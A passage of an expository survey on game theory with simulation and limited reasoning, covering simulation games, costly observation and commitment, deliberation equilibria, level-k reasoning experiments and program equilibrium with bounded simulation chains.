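Kovařík and colleagues prove that every simulation game has this pattern. Finitely many costs, which they call breakpoints, divide the range of possible costs into intervals. As the cost changes within an interval, each equilibrium continues, the simulator's probabilities stay constant, and the simulated player's probabilities change linearly. The simulated player's payoff therefore stays constant too. At a breakpoint, equilibria can appear or disappear, as they do in the trust game at c = 20.

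Each equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium of the simulation game exactly when c is at least that equilibrium's value of information, so there can be very many breakpoints. In one example, Alice and Bob want to meet at one of n cafés. For any group of two or more cafés, both players choosing at random within the group is an equilibrium, and for typical payoffs each group gives a different value of information. With ten cafés there are 1,013 such groups, so the game has more than a thousand breakpoints.

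If the simulation cost c is negative, meaning that someone pays player 1 to simulate, player 1 always simulates. The other player then in effect moves first, and chooses the action that gives them the highest payoff once player 1 best-responds. In the trust game, Bobble would always cooperate. Player 1 never simulates if c is greater than the difference between player 1's highest possible payoff and the payoff player 1 can guarantee.

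### Finding the equilibria of larger games

A low simulation cost c can make a game easier to solve. Kovařík and colleagues show this for games with generic payoffs, meaning that the result holds with probability 1 if every payoff is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Such games have no ties between payoffs. If c is positive but below the first breakpoint above zero, then in every equilibrium the players either both play a single action or both randomise between exactly two actions.

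The mixed equilibria all resemble the one in the trust game. The simulator randomizes between simulating and a baseline action, such as trusting. The simulated player randomizes between an action to which the baseline is the best reply, such as cooperating, and a deviation, such as defecting.

If the simulated player has several tempting deviations, they use only the one with the highest ratio r of gain to loss. The gain is how much more they get by deviating when the simulator plays the baseline, and the loss is how much less they get when the simulator simulates. The simulator simulates with probability r/(r + 1). Bobble gains 150 − 25 = 125 by defecting if Alice trusts blindly and loses 25 if she simulates, so r is 5 and Alice simulates with probability 5/6. Suppose Bobble could also steal a smaller amount and end up with 100. This would earn 100/6, or about 16.7, on average, which is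 less than the 25 from cooperating, so Bobble would never do it.

A computer can therefore list the best replies and check each of the few possible combinations of baseline, partner and deviation. This takes time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table, which is a million if each player has 1,000 actions.

Without generic payoffs, simulation games can be as hard to solve as any two-player game. The proof places an arbitrary game inside a trust game, so that the players play it whenever one trusts and the other defects. When simulation costs less than one third, each equilibrium of the inner game corresponds to an equilibrium with simulation in the outer one. A fast way to solve all simulation games would therefore also be a fast way to solve all two-player games.

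It is also hard to decide whether simulation is worth introducing, meaning that it adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-hard, so no fast method can solve it for every game unless P = NP. The answer is known for some kinds of game, though.

### When simulation helps and when it harms

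Simulation can help both players if mistrust of the simulated player, player 2, is the only obstacle to cooperation. A generalised trust game is one where both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if player 2 could commit to an action and player 1 then replied to it. If, in such a game, player 2 gets the same payoff from all of player 1's best replies to any given action, then at every sufficiently low simulation cost there is an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

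In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator and hurt the simulated player. For example, in a game where player 2 wins unless player 1 guesses player 2's secret number, player 1 could learn the number by simulating player 2.

Being able to simulate can also hurt the simulator. In another of the paper's examples, player 2 would play the same action whatever player 1 did, and the only equilibrium without simulation gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1. If player 1 can simulate, player 2 can benefit from committing to the other action. This adds an equilibrium in which player 2 gets 2 and player 1 gets 1, or slightly less if simulation has a small cost. Player 1 would prefer not to have the option, even though using it is voluntary.

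Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on a secret. In the password game, player 1 proposes a joint business to player 2. If player 2 accepts, both earn 100, and player 2 protects their share with a random four-letter password. Player 1 can then make one guess at the password or not guess at all. A correct guess gives player 1 a total of 200 and player 2 a payoff of −10, but a wrong one sends player 1 to prison, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so player 1 doesn't guess and the two cooperate.

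A simulation reveals the password, which is worth 100 to player 1. If simulation costs less than that, player 2 can no longer accept safely. Suppose refusing gives both players nothing. Player 2 cannot always refuse in equilibrium either, because player 1 would then have nothing to steal and would stop paying for simulations, and accepting would be safe. If simulation costs 10, player 2 accepts 10% of the time and player 1 simulates 10/11 of the time. Player 1 then averages 10 and player 2 averages nothing, whereas each would get 100 if simulation were too expensive to use.

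The best price for simulation can also be an intermediate one. Suppose Alice decides whether to do business with Bob, who then chooses one of two projects or walks out. One project is the joint business with the password. The other is a rigged guessing game in which Alice wins 150 from Bob if she simulates him and almost certainly loses 150 to him if she doesn't.

- If simulation is impossible, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out.
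- If simulation is free, Alice would win the guessing game and steal the password, so Bob walks out.
- If simulation costs 101, it costs more than the 100 that Alice would gain from the password, but much less than the guessing game could cost her.

The third case has an equilibrium in which Bob chooses the joint business 99.5% of the time and Alice simulates about a quarter of the time, which is enough to deter him from the guessing game. She averages nearly 99 and he averages about 71. When she simulates, she almost always finds that he has chosen the joint business and steals his profits, but this happens too rarely to make him walk out. The paper gives Bob's probability of choosing the guessing game as 1/400, but it must be 1/200 for Alice to be indifferent between simulating and not simulating.

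### When the simulator cannot predict the coin flips

We have assumed so far that a simulation reveals the program's exact action, even if the program chooses it at random. This is realistic if the program uses a pseudorandom generator with its seed in the source code, but not if it gets random bits from a physical device during the game. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies simulations that reveal only the probabilities of the program's actions.

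Suppose Bob submits a rock-paper-scissors robot that plays each move with probability one third. Alice learns nothing useful by simulating it. But if Bob picks at random among a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, she can simulate the chosen robot to learn which move beats it.

This difference destroys the good equilibrium in the simple trust game. The follow-up paper uses slightly different payoffs: 20 each if Alice trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates, −100 for her and 100 for him if it defects, and 0 each if she walks out. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after simulating. He can keep lowering that probability to 100/120, or about 83.3%, where her expected payoff from trusting is zero. She has already paid for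 the simulation when she decides whether to trust the robot, so its cost doesn't affect her choice.

But Alice can foresee this. If every robot she might trust leaves her with no profit, she can never recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate. The only equilibrium outcome is again that she walks out.

Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can trust Bob partially and the robot can't tell how much she has trusted it. The table again gives her payoff first:

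| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Full trust is now the best reply only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2%. If Bob chooses a lower rate, Alice switches to partial trust, which would reduce his expected payoff from about 29 to about 12. He therefore stops at 88.2%, where she still expects a profit of about 5.9 before paying for the simulation.

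Suppose simulating subtracts 2 from Alice's payoff. In equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 9/29, or about 31%, and otherwise trusts partially. When she simulates, she fully trusts the first robot and walks out if she sees the second. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, instead of zero each.

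Kovařík and colleagues generalise both results. If the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, and never picks a reply when another would be better for both players, then simulating the probabilities cannot produce an equilibrium that is better for both. The simple trust game is equivalent to a game of this kind, because the robot's choice matters only once Alice has trusted it.

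Partial trust helps under two main conditions. First, some lower level of trust must offer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does (in the example, 10/25 compared with 20/100). Second, the simulated player must gain enough from full trust that it doesn't push the simulator down to a lower level. This kind of simulation can also help when players who prefer different projects must agree on one of several and trust each other, if the payoffs meet certain other conditions.

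If Alice's simulation in the password game revealed only the probabilities of Bob's actions, she would learn that his program picks a password at random, which doesn't help her steal from him. The follow-up paper uses this advantage to construct games where simulating the probabilities makes both players better off, but simulating the exact action does not.

### Whether a small cost destroys the value of commitment

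Economists had already studied paid observation, mainly from the first mover's viewpoint. A first mover can benefit from committing to an action if the second mover sees it and adapts. The value of commitment is how much higher the first mover's equilibrium payoff is than it would be if both players moved simultaneously.

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example in which two firms choose how much to produce. The leader's payoff is listed first.

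| | Follower produces the normal amount | Follower produces less |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces the normal amount** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader produces more** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the leader and follower choose simultaneously, each produces the normal amount and gets 6. If the follower sees the leader's choice for free, the leader produces more and gets 7, while the follower produces less and gets 2. The value of commitment is the leader's gain of 1.

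Now suppose the follower must pay a small amount to see the leader's choice. If the leader always produces more, the follower already knows this and has no reason to pay. The leader could then switch to the normal amount unnoticed and get 10 instead of 7. So the only equilibrium without randomisation is the one where both get 6, however small the cost. Bagwell (1995) found a similar problem in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, where observation is free but slightly unreliable.

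Randomisation can restore the value of commitment. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, established both results for two-player games with finitely many actions. In the firms' case, suppose that observation costs 0.1. There is an equilibrium in which the leader produces more 95% of the time and the follower pays to look 75% of the time, producing less whenever it doesn't look. The leader's two choices both average 7:

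- Producing more always gives 7, because the follower produces less whether or not it looks.
- Producing the normal amount gives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.

In the equilibrium of the simulation game where the follower is the simulator, the follower gets 2.1 whether or not it simulates the leader. As the cost of simulation approaches zero, the leader produces the normal amount less and less often, but the follower still simulates 75% of the time.

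*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) gives a related result for games in which one player can buy unreliable information about the other's plans. When each player has two actions, the price determines whether the player buys information but not which information they buy, except in degenerate cases. An earlier version (Solan and Yariv, 1998) applies the idea to established firms facing a new competitor. When spying is cheap enough, some of these firms fight the competitor and others accommodate it, so a spy has something to find out.

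In some games, the first mover cannot randomise in equilibrium. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, study contests where players can choose any level of effort, such as lobbying against a rival. They assume that effort has steadily diminishing returns, so for any given chance that the rival is watching, exactly one level is best for the first mover. The first mover always chooses that level, so the rival never pays to observe it, and any positive cost of observation eliminates the value of commitment. Bobble can randomise in the trust game because it has only two very different options, which can be equally good.

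The result is different in tournaments, where the second player pays to see the first player's output, which depends on luck as well as effort. For example, a long jumper can predict a rival's effort but not the distance of the jump. The information is valuable even if the rival never randomises, so commitment keeps its value if the cost of observing is small enough. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment can also keep its value in contests if the second player can choose how precisely to observe.

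Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that commitment should usually keep its value in practice, because people are rarely certain what others will do. Morgan and Várdy (2013) find that a small observation cost makes commitment worthless in many standard economic games if players are fully rational, but not in models where players sometimes make mistakes.

In the firms' example, a little uncertainty is enough. Suppose 5% of leaders produce the normal amount out of habit. Even if all other leaders produce more, information is worth 0.1 to the follower. If looking costs 0.05, the follower always looks, and the other leaders do best by producing more, which gives them 7 instead of 6. They get the full value of commitment, and neither they nor the follower has to randomise.

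## Deciding how long to think about the opponent

In the simulation game, a player spends a fixed amount and gets a complete answer. Often a player can instead work on the opponent's problem for a while, look at the result and decide whether to continue. If the player has a limited number of steps, each one spent on the opponent's problem leaves one fewer for the player's own.

### Dividing a budget between two problems

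*Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) gives the example of two delivery companies. Each has its own vehicles and deliveries and must find short routes, but the two could also pool their work and look for joint routes. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best routes, so each company uses an algorithm that always has some plan ready and improves it with more time.

Two companies can compute without penalty until a deadline. At each step, each company can work on its own problem, the other company's problem or the joint problem. At the deadline, company 1 offers company 2 a fixed payment for using company 1's joint plan. If company 2 accepts, company 1 keeps the rest of the plan's value. Otherwise, each company uses its plan for its own problem.

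A company's strategy specifies what to compute at each step, given the results so far, and what to offer or accept. In *Bargaining with limited computation* (2001), Larson and Sandholm call a pair of such strategies a deliberation equilibrium if neither company can gain by changing what it computes or how it bargains.

Company 2 should work only on its own routes. The value of its own plan is both what it gets if it refuses and the least it will accept, so a better plan helps whether it refuses or accepts.

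Company 1's choice depends on what it knows. Suppose both companies know in advance how good each plan will be after ten hours: 50 for company 1's own plan, 40 for company 2's and 100 for the joint plan. Company 1 can offer 40 to company 2 and keep 60, which is more than the 50 it would get alone, so it spends all ten hours on the joint problem. If the joint plan were worth only 85, company 1 would keep 45, so it would spend all its time on its own routes. It never divides its time, because it will use only one of the two plans.

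### When to work on the other side's problem

Now suppose that company 2's plan will be worth either 20 or 60, with equal probability. Company 1 could find out which by spending one hour on company 2's routes. It would then have nine hours left, enough to make either a joint plan worth 98 or a plan of its own worth 49. With less than nine hours' work, either plan is worth only 10.

| What company 1 does | Expected payoff |
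|---|---|
| Works only on its own routes | 50 |
| Works only on the joint routes and offers 60 | 40 |
| Works only on the joint routes and offers 20 | 45 |
| Spends an hour on company 2's routes, then chooses | 63.5 |

In the last row, company 1 works on the joint routes and keeps 78 if company 2's plan will be worth 20. Otherwise it works on its own routes and gets 49. Larson and Sandholm call it strategic deliberation when a player computes on another player's problem to decide how to act, as company 1 does here. Like a paid simulation, this is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the player does.

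If neither company knows which of them will make the offer, there may be no equilibrium without randomisation. A company needs a good joint plan if it makes the offer and a good plan of its own if it receives one. In one of Larson and Sandholm's examples, each company has two steps of computation, and randomises between using both on the joint problem and using one on the joint problem and one on its own.

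Finding the best way to divide the time can take far more computation than finding the routes. When results are uncertain, Larson and Sandholm's method works backwards from the deadline through every combination of results that company 1 might have obtained. Their bound on its running time grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps. The model doesn't count this planning as part of the companies' computation, just as a machine game doesn't count the computation players need to choose a machine.

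### Limits and costs in auctions

Whether a bidder in an auction should think about the other bidders can depend on whether computation is limited or costly. Suppose Alice and Bob bid for a delivery contract in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each should bid what the contract is worth to them, or its expected value if they don't know what it is worth.

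The contract is worth 0 or 100 to Alice, with equal probability, and finding out costs her 6. Bob knows his own value, which is 60 or 120 with equal probability, and bids it. Alice can work out Bob's value at a cost of 1.

| What Alice does | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Bids 50 without computing anything | 0 |
| Works out her own value, then bids it | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Works out Bob's value, and her own only if his is 60 | 0.5 × (20 − 6) − 1 = 6 |

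If Bob's value is 120, Alice can't win at a profit, so she saves the 6. She can use Bob's value to decide whether her own is worth computing, even though it doesn't affect how much she should bid.

If computation were free but she had time for only one of the two calculations, she should work out her own value, for an expected profit of 10. If she worked out Bob's value instead, she would still bid 50 and always lose. In a second-price auction for a single item, strategic deliberation can therefore be worthwhile when computation is costly, but not when it is free but limited.

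In other auctions, thinking about the opponent can be worthwhile even under a time limit. If winners pay their own bids, knowing Bob's value helps Alice judge how low she can bid. If there are several items and she has time to value only one, a quick look at Bob's problem could show her which items she has no chance of winning.

In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm proved that no mechanism can remove this incentive if its outcome depends on the bidders' strategies, it leaves the computing to the bidders, and it never leads one bidder to rule out another's true preferences.

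### One more round of reasoning

Players who can't read each other's code must also decide how long to think about each other. Economists often describe this thinking as a series of rounds. A player starts with an obvious choice, then works out the best reply to it, the best reply to that reply, and so on.

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) use a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens. If both name the same number, each gets 10 extra.

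The obvious choice is 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, which earns 39 tokens, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. The best reply to 11 is 11, so it is an equilibrium for both players to name 11. A level-3 player takes three of these steps down from 20 and names 17.

In Alaoui and Penta's model, a player takes another round only if its value is at least its cost. Let v(k) be the value of round k and c(k) its cost. The player's limit is

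k̂ = min {k : c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)}.

If no k meets these conditions, the player never stops. Suppose that the rounds cost a player the following amounts:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

If every round has a value of 5, the player stops after round 2. If the value is 8, the player stops after round 3, and if it is 10, the player continues to round 11. Costs can fall like this when a player suddenly sees the pattern. But the player looks only one round ahead, so one who stops after round 2 doesn't discover that the later rounds have lower costs.

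A player cannot know how much they will actually gain from reasoning before doing it, so v(k) does not measure that gain. Alaoui and Penta assume that it depends only on the payoffs of the game. One measure they use is the most that a player could gain by replacing their current choice, across all the choices the opponent might make. For a player whose current choice is 20, this is 18 tokens with a bonus of 20, and 78 with a bonus of 80. Raising the bonus doesn't change the steps of reasoning, so Alaoui and Penta assume that the costs of those steps stay the same too.

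### A player's own limit and the opponent's

A player's choice depends on both how far they can reason and how far they expect the opponent to reason. Suppose Alice can manage five rounds but expects Bob to stop after two. She should play at level 3, one level above him, and name 17 instead of 15.

If Bob would really stop after seven rounds, Alice can't follow his reasoning that far. The most she can attribute to him is four rounds, so she plays at level 5. In general, let K be the number of rounds at which Bob would stop, given his stakes and the costs that Alice attributes to him. If she assumes that he judges her ability correctly, she plays at level

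1 + min(k̂ − 1, K),

where k̂ is her own limit. Her limit therefore determines her choice only if she thinks Bob can reason at least about as far as she can. Giving her a stronger incentive to think makes no difference if she already expects him to stop well before her limit.

Alice's choice can also depend on what she thinks Bob believes about her. Suppose she thinks he can manage three rounds but he expects her to manage only one. She then expects him to play at level 2, so she plays at level 3 instead of level 4.

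### Testing the stopping rule in the laboratory

Alaoui and Penta tested these predictions with 120 undergraduates at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In half the sessions, they labelled students "math and sciences" or "humanities" by subject. In the other half, they labelled them "high" or "low" by their scores on a test of logic and strategic reasoning. Group I here means the students labelled "math and sciences" or "high", and group II means the others. Alaoui and Penta expected the students to regard group I as better at such games.

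Each student played every version of the game twice, with a new opponent each time and no feedback between games. The bonus was either 20 or 80 tokens for both players, and a token was worth five euro cents. Students played against an opponent from their own group, an opponent from the other group, or a number that someone in the other group had chosen when playing against a member of their own group. The third version tested whether students consider who their opponent expects to face.

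| Group and opponent | Average choice, bonus of 20 | Average choice, bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Group I against group I | 17.32 | 16.81 |
| Group I against group II | 17.69 | 17.05 |
| Group I against a choice made within group II | 17.94 | 16.79 |
| Group II against group II | 16.86 | 16.22 |
| Group II against group I | 16.77 | 16.03 |
| Group II against a choice made within group I | 16.93 | 15.96 |

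The higher bonus lowered the average choice in all six comparisons, by between about 0.5 and slightly more than 1, and every difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Quadrupling the bonus therefore moved the average student by roughly one round or less.

The opponent's label had a weaker effect. With the low bonus, group I chose higher numbers against group II than against its own members, as the model predicts, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The difference between the first and third rows was clearer. Group II's choices didn't change measurably with the opponent, and neither group showed a clear pattern with the high bonus.

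Group II also chose lower numbers than group I in every version, so a low number is not a reliable sign of ability. Players also did not necessarily earn more by reasoning for more rounds. When members of group I played each other for the low bonus, naming 18 would have earned about 25 tokens on average against the numbers they chose, while naming the equilibrium number, 11, would have earned less than 12.

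Another possible explanation for the effect of the bonus is that a larger one makes lower numbers more attractive even to students who think no further. Suppose a student expects the opponent to name 19 with probability 0.32, and 18 or 17 with probability 0.34 each. With a bonus of 20, naming 18 earns 27.8 tokens on average and naming 17 earns 27.2. With a bonus of 80, naming 18 earns 47.0 and naming 17 earns 47.6. The student should then switch from 18 to 17, because the token lost by naming a lower number matters less when the bonus is large.

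### Separating ability from beliefs

In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2017) avoided this problem by teaching 80 of the 120 students the whole chain of reasoning, down to 11. These students then played for the low bonus against opponents who had not been taught it. The teaching should make no difference to a student who had named 17 only because they expected the opponent to name 18, but it might change the choice of a student who had been unable to reason further.

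Against opponents from their own group, students' choices fell by an average of 0.71 in group I and 0.85 in group II. Group II's choices against group I fell by 1.92, but group I's choices against group II didn't change significantly. This fits the prediction that a player's own limit matters most against opponents who seem more capable. The tutorial may also have made 11 look like the right answer, but this alone doesn't explain why group I changed its choices against one group and not the other.

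Alaoui and Penta then tested 60 new students without labels. The tutorial had no significant effect on them, which suggests that their choices depended mainly on their beliefs about their opponents.

The same 60 students also played for a bonus of 80 against numbers that opponents had chosen in a game where both players' bonus was 20. They chose somewhat lower numbers than in the ordinary low-bonus game (p = 0.054), although the change in their own payoffs could explain this without any extra thinking. When the opponents' bonus was also 80, the average choice fell by a further 0.55 (p = 0.023). The students' own payoffs were the same in these last two versions, so this drop is better evidence that they took their opponents' incentives into account.

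### From people to programs

These experiments support the idea that people think further when more is at stake. But nobody in them reads source code, and the number of rounds that students took is weak evidence of how many a program should take.

The effort of reasoning is easier to study in programs than in people, because researchers can measure a program's computation directly. They must infer a person's effort from choices, or from related evidence such as the time taken. In *R2-B2* (2020), an algorithm for repeated games, each extra level of reasoning about the opponent requires one more optimisation, so the paper expects players to favour lower levels.

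Programs may also have better information than the students did about how far the opponent will reason. The students had to guess from a label, but a program can sometimes read the step limit in the opponent's source code. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studies an intermediate case, where experimenters give a language model a description that conveys how deeply its opponent reasons. The model still has to work out the opponent's choice and the best reply to it.

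When programs can read each other, a stopping rule also affects what the opponent does. Suppose Alice submits a program that always takes three rounds and names 17. Bob's program can read this and name 16, which earns him 36 tokens with the low bonus, while Alice gets 17. If her program took four rounds and named 16, his could name 15. In Alaoui and Penta's model, the value of another round depends only on the game's payoffs, but here it also depends on how the opponent's program responds to the stopping rule.

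## Writing a simulating program that stops in time

A program that simulates its opponent can stop at a random point, so the opponent can't find a fixed number of rounds in its code and exploit it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses random stopping to keep two programs from simulating each other forever.

### Cooperating outright some of the time

Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, works as follows:

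1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the resulting action.

If both players submit this program, player 1's program usually runs player 2's, which usually runs player 1's again, and so on. Each program in this chain, including the first, draws a new random number and ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain continues past N programs with probability (1 − ε)^N. This approaches zero as N grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players get 3.

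To see that this is an equilibrium, note that cooperating in the one-shot game always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If player 2 cooperates with probability p and player 1 with probability y, player 2 expects 1 + 3y − p. Now let player 2 submit any program that halts, and let p be the probability that it cooperates with player 1's program. Player 1's simulation of it also cooperates with probability p, so y = ε + (1 − ε)p. Player 2 therefore expects

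1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is at most 2/3, this is highest at p = 1, where it equals 3. A player who always defects gets only 1 + 3ε, or 1.15 when ε is 0.05. If not halting counts as defecting, a program that never halts does no better than one that always defects.

The two players don't need to use the same ε. In the 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld states that any two values from 0 to 2/3 form a cooperative equilibrium as long as at least one is above zero. Extra spaces or a different programming language make no difference either, because the program responds only to what the opponent does.

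The program resembles tit for tat, with the outright cooperation in place of the first round. Oesterheld converts other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, if they respond only to the opponent's last action. The conversion doesn't work for a strategy such as grim trigger, which has to remember earlier rounds because it defects forever after a single defection.

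The program also cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, which may be a drawback because defecting would earn 4 instead of 3. On AXRP, Oesterheld argues that this may be wise against a sophisticated opponent. Such an opponent could choose at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, and each later one cooperates only if the other player's program cooperates with the one before it. A program that defects against the first might be doing so inside a simulation run by the second, which would then defect in response.

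Another drawback is the running time. A chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 when ε is 0.05 and 99 when it is 0.01. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, calls this repetition wasteful. Oesterheld replies that a program could recognise a similar opponent and draw the length of the chain without running it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it wouldn't need the length, because copying cooperation any number of times gives cooperation.

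### Adding a limit on the number of levels

Oesterheld's proof allows the chain to be as long as necessary. The following worked extension adds a limit of 100 levels. If a player's program would need more, the organiser stops it and counts the player as defecting.

When both players submit the ε-grounded program, each program times out with probability θ = (1 − ε)^100, so each player cooperates with probability 1 − θ and has an expected payoff of 3 − 2θ.

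| ε | Chance that a program times out | Payoff against the same program | Payoff against an opponent that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 2.27 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 13% | 2.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 2.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.003% | 3.00 | 0.90 |

With a small ε, a program loses less to defectors but times out more often. Each player's program runs its own chain, so when ε is 0.01, both players cooperate in only about 40% of games.

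The best ε depends on how common defectors are. Suppose some players always defect and all the others submit the ε-grounded program with the same ε. The others do best with an ε of about 0.07 if 10% of players are defectors, 0.05 if half are, and 0.03 if 90% are. With a limit of N, the chance of a timeout is roughly e^(−εN), so doubling the limit lets players halve ε with about the same risk.

Because of the limit, the pair is also no longer an exact equilibrium. If player 2 switches to a program that always cooperates, neither program ever times out, so player 2 gets 3 instead of 3 − 2θ. The gain is only about 0.01 when ε is 0.05, but 0.73 when ε is 0.01. A program that can't tell how much time remains can't earn more than 3. It has at least as much time in the real game as in a simulation, so whenever it would cooperate in the simulation, it would also cooperate in the real game.

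Counting a timeout as cooperation would let two ε-grounded programs always cooperate. But an opponent could then take so long to defect that every simulation of it timed out.

### Timers inside timers

An organiser's time limit stops the whole chain of simulations at once. If programs also set timers on the programs they run, a timeout deep in the chain can determine the final action.

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, a program that runs its opponent for up to one second and copies its action, or defects if time runs out. When two BudgetBots meet, each starts a chain of simulations that cannot end by itself. The outermost timer started first, so it expires before any of the inner ones, and each submitted program defects after one second.

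The result changes if the timers have different lengths. Suppose Alice's program allows one second and Bob's allows ten milliseconds. Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's again. After ten milliseconds, the simulated copy of Bob's program times out and defects. Alice's program copies this and defects too, with 99% of its time left. The same would happen with any number of copying programs in between, so the shortest timer can decide the outcome for programs with much longer ones.

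BudgetBot can also time out against the ε-grounded program. Only the ε-grounded program can end a chain by cooperating outright, and it runs at only every second level. If both programs have enough time for 100 levels, the chain overruns with probability (1 − ε)^50. With ε at 0.05, this is 7.7%, compared with 0.6% for two ε-grounded programs.

A commenter on the post suggests giving each submitted program a fixed number of steps, called gas, and letting it pass some of them to the programs it runs. The share passed on strongly affects how long the chain of simulations can be. Suppose the first program gets 10,000 steps and each level needs 100 for its own work. If each program passes on all its remaining steps, the chain can have 100 levels. If each passes on half of them, the chain can have only six, and at an ε of 0.05 it runs out of gas 74% of the time.

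Passing a gas allotment down the chain can also let a program detect whether it is being simulated. An opponent receives the full 10,000 steps only in the real game, so it can defect when it receives them all and cooperate when it receives fewer. The ε-grounded program would then always cooperate, and the opponent's player would get 4. To prevent this, the allotment must be hidden from the programs or vary unpredictably.

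### Why two opponents are harder than one

In a three-player game, the obvious extension of the ε-grounded program immediately cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents. Each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. With ε = 0.05, that is 1.9, so the expected number of runs nearly doubles at each level of simulation and exceeds 600 at the tenth.

Let h be the probability that the program halts. Either it stops at once, or both of its simulations must halt, so

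h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues choose between them using the probability that the tree of simulations has at most t levels below the submitted program. That probability starts at ε and rises with t, but if ε is less than one half, it never exceeds ε/(1 − ε), so h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.05, three such programs halt only about 5% of the time. They halt with probability 1 if ε is at least one half, but then they ignore their opponents at least half the time.

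Sometimes a program needs to simulate only one opponent, chosen at random. Suppose that in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, while each defector keeps 2. If all three programs copy a randomly chosen opponent, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs don't need to know who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

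This fails when the punishment has to target a particular player. In another game from the paper, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or keep 8, and player 1 can punish only by moving 3 from one of them to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds that it defects, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have started the defection or may be punishing player 3.

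### Setting the depth before simulating

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, make programs halt in games with more than two players by having the programs share a source of randomness. Every program at the same depth gets the same random result, so all the simulations stop together. But each program has to output the probabilities of its actions, not just an action.

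Cooper and colleagues need only the actions. Their programs receive a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of their input, and can choose which sequence to give to the programs they simulate. Each program works as follows:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is zero, it plays its opening action without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on T shortened versions of the sequence. It removes the first T numbers for the earliest round, then the first T − 1, and so on down to one.
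4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its action for the next round.

For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Then T is 3. The program first runs every player's program on the sequence starting at 0.02, which produces their opening actions. It then runs them on the sequence starting at 0.88, with one earlier round as history, and on the sequence starting at 0.31, with two. It now has three rounds of history and plays its action for round four.

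Every simulation receives a shorter sequence than the program that started it did, so no chain can be more than T simulations deep. The programs halt with probability 1 even if they use different values of ε. They can also use the whole history, so they can play grim trigger and identify who defected first.

A program with many earlier rounds would still repeat the same simulations many times. With three players and a T of 20, it would make about a trillion runs (4^20 − 1), of which only 60 are different. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below one half. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, as long as choosing an action from the history is reasonably fast.

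### Why shared randomness matters

If all the programs receive the same random sequence, they are all on the same round. The game then corresponds to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, in which only the last round is real. A program cannot tell whether its action is real or simulated by a program on a later round, so defecting may lead to punishment.

Cooper and colleagues use this correspondence to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. Programs of this kind can sustain any average payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their random choices, if each player gets more than their minimax payoff and ε is small enough.

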